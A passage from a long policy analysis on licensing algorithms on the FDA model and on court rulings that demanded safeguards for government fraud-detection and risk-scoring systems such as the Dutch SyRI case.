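Congress built the American system of drug approval in response to disasters. The Food and Drug Act of 1906 set rules on purity and labelling but let companies sell most drugs untested. In 1937 a manufacturer in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without checking whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within a set time, the company could sell it.

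The gap in that law became clear in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. The company had run no controlled trials, Tutt writes, and had already distributed the drug widely, because doctors could legally give patients any new drug if they called it an experiment. The FDA held up the application for about a year because the evidence didn't support the company's claims. During that year it emerged that thalidomide causes severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies. It also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not act on an application.

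A new drug now goes through these stages:

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals, and asks the FDA to let it start testing on people.
2. In phase 1, usually with 20 to 100 people, it looks for a safe dose.
3. In phase 2, with up to several hundred patients, it looks for signs that the drug works and for common side effects.
4. In phase 3, usually with several hundred to 3,000 patients, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
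5. The FDA reviews the data and approves the drug for specified uses, or refuses.
6. After approval, the company has to report harmful side effects. The FDA can demand more studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

The last stage matters because trials are too small to find rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of containing no case of it.

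Drug companies comply with the approval process because they earn nothing from an unapproved drug. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines, which large technology firms can treat as a routine expense. It also reports an argument by the law professor Amy Kapczynski that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The main attraction of requiring approval for algorithms is that it would give vendors a similar reason to produce evidence. Vendors leave performance results off the GovAI Coalition's form with little consequence, whereas a drug company that left them out of its application could not sell the drug.

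### Proposals to license algorithms

Tutt's agency would approve an algorithm only if the company showed that it was safe and effective for its intended use, and that the company would take steps to prevent harmful misuse. He argues that lawsuits come too late and work badly for algorithms, because it is hard to tell an algorithm's mistake from bad luck, or to divide blame among the developer, the seller of the training data and the user. The agency could also limit its approval. For example, it might approve a self-driving system for motorways only, and the company would face sanctions if it marketed the system for city streets.

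Tutt suggests that the agency regulate only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types of algorithm, so most would be exempt from review. Tutt's scale runs from Type 0, a "white box" that follows fixed instructions, to systems that improve themselves. The scale is a poor guide to harm in public administration. Robodebt, for example, calculated debts by averaging income, which is simple arithmetic and would count as a white box.

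He also gives sample performance standards. For a hiring algorithm, the company would have to show with 95 per cent confidence that the selected pool did not under-represent any protected group by more than 20 per cent. For a self-driving car, it would have to show fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even a car that never had a fatal accident would need to drive about 265 million miles to show that it met this standard. A company could hardly test a car that far before release, so an algorithm regulator would depend on monitoring after approval at least as much as the FDA does.

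Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose a licence for high-risk systems that puts the burden of proof on the provider. A system would be unlawful until its provider showed that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They build on the GDPR, which already requires organisations to demonstrate that their use of personal data complies with the law but doesn't generally require them to get permission first. The provider would publish its justification or a summary. Regulators could audit licence holders and require renewals, and could pay for this work from fees.

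Putting the burden of proof on the DWP would have changed the outcome for its advances model. The Independent Monitoring Authority looked for evidence that the model discriminated by nationality, was reassured, and took no further action. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's rule, the department would have had to show that the higher flagging rate for non-UK nationals reflected more fraud, not a bias that its staff share with the model. It would have struggled, because it counts a refusal by staff as proof that a flag was right.

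A licence can also depend on what the algorithm is for. Malgieri and Pasquale describe how researchers detected signs of Parkinson's disease in the way people moved a computer mouse. They would license health care providers to use this for early diagnosis and forbid it to anyone who meant to discriminate. They think facial recognition may be justified against terrorists but not to "ferret out benefits fraud", however accurate it is.

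They prefer refusing a system early to banning it later because people come to depend on it. When Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023, some users were distressed. In Arkansas, the court's ban on the care formula left hundreds of applications waiting.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA, is more sceptical. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell consider approval for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They argue that simply copying drug regulation would work badly, because the product is hard to define when many companies adapt the same model, and the possible harms are too uncertain to design a trial around. They leave room for approval later, once testing methods improve and regulators have learned from other rules. A fraud score is an easier case, since it has a narrow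 purpose and its likely harms are familiar. The product is still hard to define, because the harm also depends on the cut-off score, the staff who handle flagged claims and the appeals process.

Other writers have defended requiring approval for frontier models. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out what a government would need to put in place first, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a scheme modelled on the American drug, aviation and nuclear regulators would survive a US constitutional challenge. Malgieri and Pasquale answer the free speech objection by comparing a licence to a parade permit, which restricts when and how people march but not what they say.

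The American proposals of 2026 are mostly about catastrophes. Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The AI company Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under it, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model could foreseeably and soon cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. An algorithm that wrongly stopped 10,000 people's benefits would meet none of these conditions. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require federal approval before any high-risk system is released, but it is a framework and not yet a bill, according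 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

### A fraud score as the applicant

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that picks out benefit claims for investigation, and a regulator makes it follow the drug stages.

| Stage | Medicine | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Laboratory and animal tests | The company runs the model on past claims that auditors have checked |
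| Phase 1 | A few dozen people, to find a safe dose | The model scores live claims, but nobody acts on the scores |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | One office acts on a few hundred scores, and auditors recheck every refusal |
| Phase 3 | Randomised comparison | Several offices use the model for a random share of claims and their old method for the rest |
| Approval | Specified uses | A named version, benefit, population and cut-off score |
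| After approval | Reports of side effects, possible withdrawal | Reports of wrongful refusals, possible suspension |

Algorithms can be tested in this way. Amsterdam tested Smart Check on old files, then on live applications, and stopped when the live results were bad. The Colorado child-protection trial closely resembled a phase 3 drug trial. But the analogy with medicines is imperfect in several ways.

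A drug that lowers blood pressure in one city will usually lower it in the next, but a fraud score may not carry over so well, even if it flags the same proportions of fraudulent and honest claims. As with a diagnostic test, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a model flags 60 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of honest ones. In a county where 4 per cent of claims are fraudulent, 10,000 claims would produce 240 correct flags and 480 wrong ones, so one flagged claim in three would be fraudulent. In a county where 1 per cent are fraudulent, the same number of claims would produce 60 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so about one in nine would be. In practice the model's flagging rates would change too, because people's incomes, rents and family arrangements differ. A nationally approved model would therefore still need a local check before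 each launch.

Frequent updates are the next difficulty. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, while Canada's immigration department retrains its visa model every three months. The FDA aims to decide a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. At that pace, the department would have retrained the model three times before it got a decision on the original version.

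A drug trial also needs an endpoint, the result that decides whether the drug has worked, such as survival after five years. For algorithms, the AI Now Institute (2024) found no consensus on what counts as efficacy. Fairness is even less settled. If the regulator applied Tutt's 20 per cent margin to the rate at which the DWP's advances model flags people, the model would fail badly, because it flags non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. If the margin applied instead to the share of flagged requests that staff refuse, the model would pass easily, with a ratio of 0.97. The data can't determine which test is right. Unless a legislature chose the endpoint, the regulator would be making a political decision and presenting it as a scientific one.

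Algorithms also have no dose. Phase 1 trials work because a patient can take less of a drug and so run less risk. The closest equivalent is the cut-off score, but raising it only reduces the number of people the agency flags, and each person still flagged faces the same delay or refusal. A patient who takes a drug usually also gets the benefit, and has agreed to the risk, whereas a wrongly flagged claimant can't decline to take part and is harmed while taxpayers get the savings. A regulator that simply added up benefits and harms, as it might for a drug, could therefore approve a score that hurts a few people badly to save everyone else a little money.

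Drug law controls sales, but agencies often build their own models. The DWP trained the advances model itself, so a ban on selling unapproved algorithms wouldn't have applied to it. The rule would have to cover use, as Malgieri and Pasquale's could. The same problem arises when American hospitals develop AI for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for academic medical centres that do this, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

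### AI medical devices

The FDA already decides whether companies may sell AI software that, for example, looks for tumours in scans. These decisions are the best available evidence on approving algorithms, though the process is much less demanding than the one for drugs. Device law sorts products into three classes by risk, and only the highest, Class III, normally needs full pre-market approval with clinical evidence. Most AI devices have been in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A company can bring these to market through the 510(k) route by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, it can use the De Novo route.

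The FDA grants a 510(k) clearance when it finds a new device similar enough to an older one. The older device may have been cleared the same way, so a chain of clearances can contain no clinical trial. Under the same rule for fraud scores, a vendor could get approval by showing that its product resembled a rival's that agencies had used for years without measuring its errors.

The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024. The total passed 800 in May 2024 and has since passed 1,200. About 96 per cent came through the 510(k) pathway.

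Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public summaries of 903 of these devices. Only about 56 per cent of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and roughly a quarter stated that there had been none. About 2 per cent of the studies were randomised, and fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women. Companies may hold more data than the summaries include, but a hospital choosing a product can't see it. A regulator that wanted to know whether a fraud score treats groups equally would have to ask for separate results for each group.

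Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted recalls among 950 AI-enabled medical devices. Sixty devices, or 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls, about 43 per cent of which came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation. The 6 per cent figure isn't the share of dangerous devices, because a recall can be a minor software fix. It could also understate the share with serious faults, because someone has to notice a fault and report it. According to STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026), the GAO reported in 2024 that the FDA considered its own market surveillance "inadequate". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA as the most accountable of the AI regimes it compares, but finds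 that after authorisation the burden shifts largely to the manufacturer's own reports.

The FDA has a partial solution for updates that would transfer well. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, setting out which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new review. A benefits agency could get approval to retrain a fraud score every quarter, as long as its accuracy on a fresh random sample stayed above a fixed level and no group's rate of wrongful flags exceeded a set limit. A new input, such as travel records, would fall outside the plan and need a new application. The weak point is deciding who checks that the limits are met. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reports criticism that the FDA's original proposal included little about monitoring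 and suggested that manufacturers might do it themselves.

Harrison.ai, which sells software that reads scans, asked the FDA to let some AI devices onto the market without individual review. It proposed relying on monitoring after sale, the part of the system that the FDA considers inadequate. The FDA refused. According to the blog post *Breaking News* (2026), officials replied that a good development process doesn't remove the need to review the product, and that change control plans already serve many of the company's aims.

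Generative AI, which writes open-ended text instead of choosing from a fixed list of findings, fits the device system less well. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, not yet policy, that outlines a "competency assessment" for such devices, loosely based on the training of doctors. Before a device reached patients, the assessment would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation that the device works as it should. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the scrutiny would depend on how much the output matters to the patient and how independently the device acts.

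In Britain, a commission set up by the medicines regulator has recommended "L-plate" approvals, named after the sign on a learner driver's car. *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* (Mills, 2026) reports that a manufacturer would get provisional permission and have to prove safety in real use before getting full approval. This seems a better model for benefits algorithms than the drug stages, since the evidence would come from the place where the algorithm is used and would keep coming. W. Nicholson Price had argued for something similar in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, proposing that hospitals and insurers evaluate medical algorithms alongside the FDA, using information that developers had to disclose.

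### The provider's own check under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires a check before sale, called a conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses, including those in employment, education and public benefits, the provider does this alone. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system complies, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems, and for products such as medical devices if the laws covering them already require it.

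An agency that builds a model for its own use counts as the provider, so it would assess the model itself. Authorities can later impose fines or take other measures against an unlawful system, but nobody outside the provider has to approve a system before launch.

| | Who must agree before use | What the applicant shows | What happens after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | FDA | Safety and effectiveness, from controlled trials | New review for new uses and major changes |
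| Most AI medical devices | FDA | Similarity to a device already on sale | New review for significant changes, unless an agreed plan covers them |
| Most high-risk systems under the AI Act | Nobody outside the provider | Compliance with the Act, by the provider's own check | The provider repeats its check after substantial changes it hadn't planned for |
| Malgieri and Pasquale's licence | A public authority | That the system is fair, accurate and lawful | Audits or renewals |

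Malgieri and Pasquale called the draft Act a "timid" version of control before use, objecting that it covered a fixed list of uses, had no general principle of fairness and didn't oblige providers to publish their justification. Self-assessment is cheaper and faster than a licence, and a conscientious provider may learn as much from it. But it isn't binding in the way drug approval is, because a provider with weak evidence can still sign the declaration. The EU has postponed these duties for most high-risk uses, so there is no record yet of how providers behave under them.

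### What the record of medicines can prove

Drug laws have for decades kept a large industry's products off the market until companies produce evidence, so it is possible for a government to run such a system. These laws don't show how much harm approval would prevent among algorithms. Even for drugs the effect is hard to measure, because the laws of 1938 and 1962 applied to the whole country at once and left no comparison group. Writers therefore tend to rely on individual cases, with supporters of approval citing thalidomide and opponents citing delayed heart drugs.

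Tutt argues that in the history of drug regulation, crises led the public to demand more control, and he wanted lawmakers to act before a crisis came. Benefits algorithms have since caused crises. Robodebt led to a royal commission, and Michigan's fraud system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, but neither led to a drug-style approval law, perhaps because wrongful debts frighten voters less than poisoned medicine does.

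The device record is a closer comparison because it concerns software. But a doctor who uses a bad cancer detector may learn of its error from a biopsy, while a caseworker who refuses an honest claimant may never learn of the mistake. The customer for a device also wants it to be accurate for the patient's sake, whereas an agency under pressure to save money may be content with a score that flags too many people.

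### Delay

The most common objection to approval is that people suffer while they wait. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, an early beta blocker (a class of heart drugs), which the FDA approved three years after Europeans could get it. The article cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) makes the same case for AI devices, citing a review in which 97 per cent of eye-care AI products were available in the EU and only 8 per cent in the United States. These figures measure availability, though, and don't show whether European patients have better eyesight as a result.

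The harm from delaying approval depends on the algorithm. The DWP put the advances model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, so a year's wait would have cost it less than about £1.7 million. Delaying the Colorado tool for a year might have led to more injured children. A regulator could let tools that bring people help start early on a provisional licence, and require full evidence before approving tools that take money away. People would dispute how to classify some tools, such as a child-protection score, which does both.

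### Capture

Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate, or the politicians those companies can influence. Tutt concedes that a single powerful agency runs this risk, but thinks the alternative is incoherence and inaction. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification", in which approval becomes a formality and distracts from the enforcement of existing law. The fees Malgieri and Pasquale propose would make the regulator depend partly on applicants for money, as the FDA does. This is less troubling than letting a provider pick and pay its own auditor, because an applicant who dislikes the regulator can't switch to another.

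Events in Washington in May 2026 suggest how easily an approval regime can be abandoned when it has no statute behind it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had compared a planned executive order on AI to the FDA. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reports that the draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump still postponed it on the day he was due to sign, after calls from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks. Görgen adds that the draft gave the testing to the National Security Agency, whose evaluations are classified, whereas the FDA is a civilian body whose decisions people can read and challenge in court. In July an outgoing White House adviser said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). AP's *Beyond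 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord six technology executives signed with Trump in September is also voluntary.

For benefits algorithms the applicant would often be a government department, and a minister who wants a fraud score in place before the next budget may have influence over the regulator's funding or leadership. Fixed terms for the regulator's head and a duty to publish its reasoning would help it resist such pressure, for the reasons Laux gives in proposing institutionalised distrust.

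### Advantage to large firms

Approval, like the tests Green wants from agencies, costs nearly the same for a small applicant as for a large one. Suppose the trials and paperwork for a fraud score come to $2 million. A vendor with 200 agencies as customers could recover that by charging each $10,000, while one with four customers would have to charge $500,000, so the large vendor might welcome the rule.

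Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the biggest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people, and gradually extend the duties to smaller ones. They acknowledge that a start-up scoring students could also do great harm. A county with 50,000 households on rent support would fall below the threshold too, though its tool could cause any of those households to lose their home. The threshold should therefore probably depend on what the system can do to a person, and size should affect only the fee. The FDA does something like this when it waives the application fee for a small company's first drug.

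A regulator could cut the cost further by keeping its own set of audited claims, drawn from many agencies, and running each applicant's model on it. Small vendors would not have to find and check thousands of cases, and no vendor could choose cases that favored its model. The regulator would need to keep the claims secret and replace them often, or companies would build models to pass the test.

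## Court judgments that demand safeguards for the whole system

Where no regulator has to approve an algorithm before launch, a judge is often the first outsider who can stop it. Most lawsuits over government decisions concern one person's result, and a claimant who wins usually gets a new decision from the same system. In a few cases, courts have instead examined the rules under which an agency runs the system and ruled on which safeguards were missing. The fullest example is the Dutch case on SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system the government used to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud.

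### How SyRI worked

Dutch agencies compared their files long before any statute mentioned SyRI. In a project launched in 2005, officials used water consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from January 2014. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, both objected that the plans barely limited the personal data agencies could use. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the government largely ignored these objections, and parliament adopted the legislation without debate.

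In its judgment of 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) set out the steps of a SyRI project:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project.
2. They sent their files to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The files could cover 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education and health insurance.
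3. The Bureau replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, and a total above a cut-off counted as a potential hit.
4. The Bureau restored the identities behind the hits and sent those files to the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate, whose analysts removed false positives and made the final selection.
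5. The minister sent a risk report on each selected person or company to the bodies taking part. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

SyRI had two human checks. Analysts looked at the hits before the minister reported anyone, and an official had to examine any discrepancy before making a decision with legal consequences. But nobody had to tell people that their data had gone through the system. The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, and a person could ask whether the register held a report on them, which few would do unless they already suspected it.

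The government kept the risk model secret, even from parliament, because it feared that fraudsters would adapt. It published a few examples of warning signs, such as a sharp rise in someone's bank balance or several garages combined with several vehicles. In court it added that the points for a warning sign depended partly on how unusual the sign was.

Rarity alone is a poor measure of suspicion. Suppose 1 household in 100 rents several garages and 3 per cent of those households commit fraud, while 1 in 10 has mismatched addresses and 12 per cent of those commit fraud. Renting several garages is ten times rarer than having mismatched addresses, but it is much weaker evidence of fraud. A validation study would show whether the model gave rare traits too much weight. The State said that the inspectorate had validated the model, but gave the court no way to check.

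### Who sued, and what they had to prove

In March 2018 a coalition of privacy and human rights groups, an organisation of psychotherapy practices, a national council of benefit clients and two well-known writers sued the State. A large trade union confederation joined them, and Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a letter about the digital welfare state. Dutch law lets associations sue in the general interest, which proved essential because the court refused to hear the two writers' claims. They had offered no facts suggesting a concrete link between their lives and SyRI's data. Few individuals could have offered such facts, given how little the ministry had to disclose.

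The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Dutch judges can set aside an Act of Parliament if it conflicts with a binding treaty, but they may not test it against the Dutch constitution. Under Article 8, a government may interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society.

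Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life. The court left open whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough to satisfy the first condition. On the second, it agreed with the State that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The claimants didn't dispute the State's estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud.

On necessity, the claimants argued that the SyRI projects had achieved nothing. The court replied that Article 8 doesn't require a government to establish in advance that an instrument works, and that SyRI wasn't an unsuitable tool. This standard is much lower than Green's, which would have required the evidence before the first project. A court applying the same reasoning could uphold a well-documented system that found almost no fraud.

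The State lost on the last part of the test, which requires a fair balance between the benefit to society and the intrusion. To judge the balance, the court borrowed three principles from the GDPR: people should be able to learn what happens to their data, agencies should use data only for specified purposes, and they should use no more than they need. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius find it slightly strange to interpret the Convention through the GDPR, which protects personal data more strongly, but they see no major problem with it. They suggest one possible explanation, which is that some fraud investigations may fall outside the GDPR, whereas SyRI plainly fell under the Convention.

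### The missing safeguards

The first defect was that nobody outside the government could verify how SyRI worked. The State described the model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court found that it couldn't assess this claim, because the State had deliberately withheld the model and its indicators. The court was willing to assume that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but it was judging the legislation, which would have allowed deep learning.

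Secrecy also prevented the court from ruling out discrimination. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court found a risk that the system would make biased links based on low income or an immigration background, and it could not check whether anything neutralised that risk. It did not find that using SyRI only in these districts was unlawful in itself, or that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

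The State pointed to the analysts who removed false positives. The court held that their check was insufficient because their method for making the final selection was also secret, the people concerned were not informed of it, and the data protection authority supervised the system only in general terms and afterwards. The court objected that outsiders could examine neither the model nor the human check, so one could not make up for the other. It did not find that the analysts did their work badly.

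The second defect was the lack of an independent review before each project. Each participating body had to decide whether handing over its own files was necessary, but none had to judge the combination. Housing, debt and education records may each reveal little, but together they describe much of a family's life. The court wanted someone independent to weigh all the linked files against the project's purpose.

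A national steering group advised the minister on projects, but its advice wasn't binding and its members represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat on this group, could take part in a project, and analysed the hits. The court couldn't tell whether the inspectorate's units were properly separated. Laux's principle of limited powers is meant to prevent this overlap of roles.

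The State had also carried out only one data protection impact assessment, which covered the legislation as a whole and was done before the GDPR applied. The court did not accept this as a reason to skip assessments of individual projects, especially as the government had run only five projects since the legislation took effect.

The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model "without further legal safeguards to compensate" for it, but they did not demand that the government publish the model. A model could therefore stay partly secret if, for example, an independent body examined it and reported its conclusions. How much secrecy such a body could justify is unclear, because the court considered all the defects together and didn't say which would have been enough on its own.

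### What the court left open on Article 22

The claimants also invoked Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. They argued that neither deleting false positives nor the examination by the body that received the report amounted to meaningful human intervention. If the court had agreed, its ruling would have affected many systems in which an employee briefly checks a computer's selection.

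The court held that a SyRI risk report had no legal effect but did significantly affect a person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed. It counted this effect towards the seriousness of the intrusion. It did not decide whether SyRI's decisions were automated within the meaning of Article 22, or whether an exception applied, because it could decide the case under Article 8 without answering those questions.

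The court's reliance on Article 8 instead of Article 22 probably helped the claimants. A ruling based on Article 22 might have let the ministry repair SyRI by giving the analysts more time and authority. Under Article 8, the ministry would also have had to explain the model and submit projects to independent review. But the court did not decide how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, so a claimant flagged by a different system can't cite the judgment on that point.

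### What the claimants won

| What they asked for | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside the legislation | Granted for the provisions on SyRI, refused for the general power to share data against fraud | Only the SyRI provisions lacked sufficient safeguards |
| Publish the risk models from two projects | Refused | A separate administrative procedure exists for such requests |
| Destroy all the data collected for SyRI | Refused | The request was too general and depended on individual circumstances |
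| Rule that the tax authority had breached its duty of confidentiality | Refused | The claimants had not substantiated part of the claim and had no separate interest in the rest |

The court also ordered the State to pay costs of €3,250.51. The ruling formally applied only to the successful claimants and the people whose interests they represent, but this hardly restricted it, because one of those claimants, Privacy First, represents all citizens of the Netherlands.

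In April 2020 the government told parliament that it would not appeal and would stop using SyRI. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the State lost little, since SyRI had apparently never been very successful at finding fraud. They also warn against generalizing from the judgment, because it concerned one system, and a government that disclosed more might win a case about a similar one. The judgment may have had larger indirect effects. Some members of parliament said they should not have passed the legislation without a debate, although the childcare benefits scandal was also changing Dutch opinion at the time.

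The government was also preparing a broader law on data-sharing partnerships, known by its Dutch initials, WGS. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite an article whose title calls it SyRI's "legal successor" and "old wine in new bottles". Opponents called it "Super SyRI", and in 2021 the data protection authority advised the Senate to reject it, but the Senate passed it in 2024 and it took effect in 2025. The law covers four kinds of partnership, dealing mainly with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime and people with complex problems of care and safety.

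The WGS addresses some of the court's criticisms. Partnerships must explain the patterns and indicators behind their automated analyses to the public in accessible terms, and they must undergo privacy audits. Each also has a committee that advises on whether its processing is lawful. The committee cannot stop a project, however, and this was one of the court's objections to SyRI's steering group. Someone would have to bring a case before a court could decide whether the other safeguards make up for this.

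### Police and travel data

Three later judgments concerned systems in which people already checked the matches. South Wales Police used cameras to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist, and officers checked a match before stopping anyone. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. He lost in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

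The Court of Appeal found three defects. The force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Its impact assessment wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe rights under Article 8. And the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which breached its duty under British equality law. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The judges understood why, but held that this did not relieve the police of their duty.

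The force argued that its officers' checks guarded against bias. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying faces, and that the equality duty concerns the steps a public body takes to inform itself. A deployer therefore couldn't rely on human reviewers instead of finding out what the software did.

The court declared South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful but did not ban the technology. The force rewrote its policies and, with London's Metropolitan Police, commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference by race or sex at the setting the police used, but at lower settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The police have since resumed using live facial recognition. Of the judgments discussed here, this one has the clearest link to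 new evidence about a system's errors, though that evidence also made it easier for the police to continue using the technology.

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a much larger system, after a Belgian human rights group challenged the rules on passenger data. Airlines send booking records to national police units, which compare them with databases and with set criteria for suspicious travel. EU law already required a person to check each match. Those checks found that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, so the reviewers were evidently rejecting most of the system's matches.

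The court upheld the rules but read them narrowly. It restricted processing to terrorism and serious crime connected with air travel, and limited the use of data on flights within the EU. It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria without human involvement, partly because a reviewer who can't find out why the program flagged someone can't properly review the match. Reviewers must have clear and objective criteria, and their conclusion must prevail over the automated result. If the person sues, the court hearing the case must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The judgment therefore kept case-by-case review but limited the kinds of algorithm that governments may use with it.

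Each country then had to bring its own law into line. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was still urging governments to make the necessary changes.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in February 2023 on police laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police were using Palantir software thousands of times a year to search and connect their databases. The court accepted that such analysis could be legitimate, but held that both laws allowed it too easily. If a law permits extensive analysis, the police need concrete grounds to expect a danger to something important, such as life or liberty. A legislature that wants a lower threshold has to restrict the data and the methods.

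The court struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police there had not yet used. It gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to amend its law and let the police there keep using the software under temporary limits. The state parliament passed a new version before the deadline, and the software stayed in use. In 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, the organisation behind the complaints, challenged a similar law in Bavaria.

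### Taxes, care budgets and electricity bills

Slovakia's Constitutional Court came closest to describing an institutional safeguard in its own right. Slovak cash registers send receipts to the tax authority through a system called eKasa, and the authority used such data to assess which businesses were a risk. Members of parliament challenged the law, and in November 2021 the court ruled that this kind of automated assessment needs a specific basis in statute and three protections. People must be able to find out that the state uses the system and understand it; individuals must be able to contest its results; and someone must supervise the whole system by checking its quality and errors before and during its use. A provision that the court finds unconstitutional loses its effect at once and lapses entirely if parliament doesn't repair it within six months.

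In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge in Idaho examined the statistics behind a formula that the state's health department used to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the department at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The lawsuit, a class action that began in 2012, forced it to do so. The department had discarded about two-thirds of its records, because of errors and implausible entries, before building the formula.

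In March 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. He required the department to correct it, test it regularly, and improve the notices and appeals. The parties settled in 2017, and Idaho agreed to develop a new method, but they later had to extend the timetable. This ruling concerned the quality of the formula itself, whereas the Arkansas order was about public notice. It also required repeated testing, which the SyRI judgment didn't mention.

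In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to disclose the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check who qualifies for a discount on their bills. The transparency organisation Civio had found that BOSCO wrongly refused some eligible people, and asked for the code in 2018. Officials argued that disclosure would endanger intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court's reasoning concerned the public's ability to scrutinise programs that decide on people's rights, so the judgment should help outsiders examine other systems. But a disclosed program can go on wrongly refusing people until someone finds the mistake and the government corrects it.

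### A French system that changed during the case

In October 2024 a coalition of 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to review the score that the national family benefits fund, Cnaf, uses to choose which benefit claimants to check. The application that opened the case, *Requête introductive d'instance* by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, contested the fund's refusal to withdraw the scoring system. The coalition therefore didn't need to prove that any one result was wrong.

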